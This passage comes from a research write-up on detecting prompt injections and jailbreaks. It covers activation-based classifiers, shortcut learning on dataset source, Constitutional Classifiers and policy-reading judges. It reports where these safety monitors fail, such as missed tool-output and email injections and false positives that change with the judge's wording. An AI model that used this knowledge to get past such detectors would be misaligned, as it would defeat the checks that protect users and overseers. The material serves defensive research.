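In the first intervention, Fomin trained a classifier to recognise which dataset a prompt came from, found the 16 directions in Llama's internal values that this classifier relied on most, and removed each prompt's component along them. If those directions had carried only information about the source, removing them should have improved detection or left it unchanged. Instead, overall performance fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02 points. The effect varied widely between datasets. Performance rose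 by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, where the attacks are in the output of tools.

Fomin concludes that the directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that indicate harm. The stronger evidence is that removing the 16 directions worsened performance on unseen datasets, so they must have contained something useful beyond the training sources. The harm classifier also had 9.2% of its weight in those directions, compared with 0.4% expected by chance, but this alone would not establish an overlap, because a classifier that had learned the source as a shortcut would also put weight there.

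Some overlap between source and harm is probably unavoidable with these datasets, because AdvBench and Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, differ in both. No calculation on those two sets alone can separate the two differences. That would require adding harmless prompts in the style of AdvBench or harmful ones in the style of Dolly.

Training against a dataset classifier was also unstable. It improved performance on BIPIA by 13 points but reduced it on Mosscap by 9. Fomin did not search every setting and does not claim the method could never work.

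### Putting the concept into words

A developer can also write down what counts as malicious. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Because the same model writes both the harmful and harmless examples, the classifier can't tell them apart by their source, though the model may still write the two in different styles.

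*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reported that its classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's 2026 follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. The refusal figures are good evidence that the classifiers do not react to every alarming word, because real users' requests were not written to match the training data. The drop in jailbreak success is weaker evidence against shortcuts, because a language model wrote both the test attempts and the training examples.

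OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a language model that reads the developer's policy along with the content and reasons about whether the content breaks it. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model and doesn't need a labelled dataset, which might contain accidental correlations. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still perform better.

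The wording of the instructions then becomes a source of error. Fomin asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge about 10,000 prompts, using four versions of the instructions. He compared it with an activation classifier that had not been trained on the dataset being tested.

| Judge's instructions | Hidden injections caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names this type of attack | 23.5% | 0.5% |
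| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Tells the judge to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Activation classifier, for comparison | 68.2% | 3.4% |

The "security analyst" wording made the judge flag much more of everything, including 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. Naming the attack helped the judge catch more attacks with fewer false alarms. That version may have conveyed the concept better, while the analyst version mostly lowered the judge's threshold. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and none of these instructions was a detailed policy, so the results do not show how much a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard would vary.

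A judge can also bring biases from its own training. Törnberg, for example, found that models rated messages in African American English as toxic more often than the same messages in standard English. A written policy may not prevent this, because the model still has to decide whether a message is, say, "abusive". As with any other detector, the developer can test the judge on pairs of messages that differ only in dialect.

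### Larger models

A larger language model might represent harm more clearly, making the core feature easier for a classifier to use. But it can also memorise more exceptions, which is why *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes very large models as more prone to shortcuts.

In Fomin's tests, classifiers built on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B did better on unseen datasets than those built on two Qwen models with 2 and 4 billion parameters. But these models come from different companies and differ in more than size. Within the Llama family, size barely changed the AUC on unseen datasets, which was 0.912 with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.910 with Llama 3.3 70B. However, detection of InjecAgent attacks fell from 98.9% with the smaller model to between 29% and 65% with the larger one, depending on which layer the classifier used. A classifier that used sparse-autoencoder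 features of the larger model caught all of these attacks, so the model contained the information needed to detect them, but the ordinary classifier had not learned to use it.

Text filters show a similar pattern. Shire and Kim chose each filter's threshold to minimise false positives on public prompts while keeping its F1 score at 0.95 or more. The lowest false-positive rate was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 27.7% for the smaller DistilBERT and 24.1% for a classifier based on word counts. All three learned from the same examples, and the pretrained networks gained little from their greater ability to use context.

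A general-purpose model that had not trained on those examples did no better in Li and Liu's 2024 tests. GPT-4o flagged 13.3% of NotInject prompts and caught 79.1% of attacks, almost the same as their much smaller filter. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these results don't show whether the newest models make better judges. The Llama comparison does suggest that a larger base model is unlikely to solve the problem if the classifier is trained on the same flawed collection.
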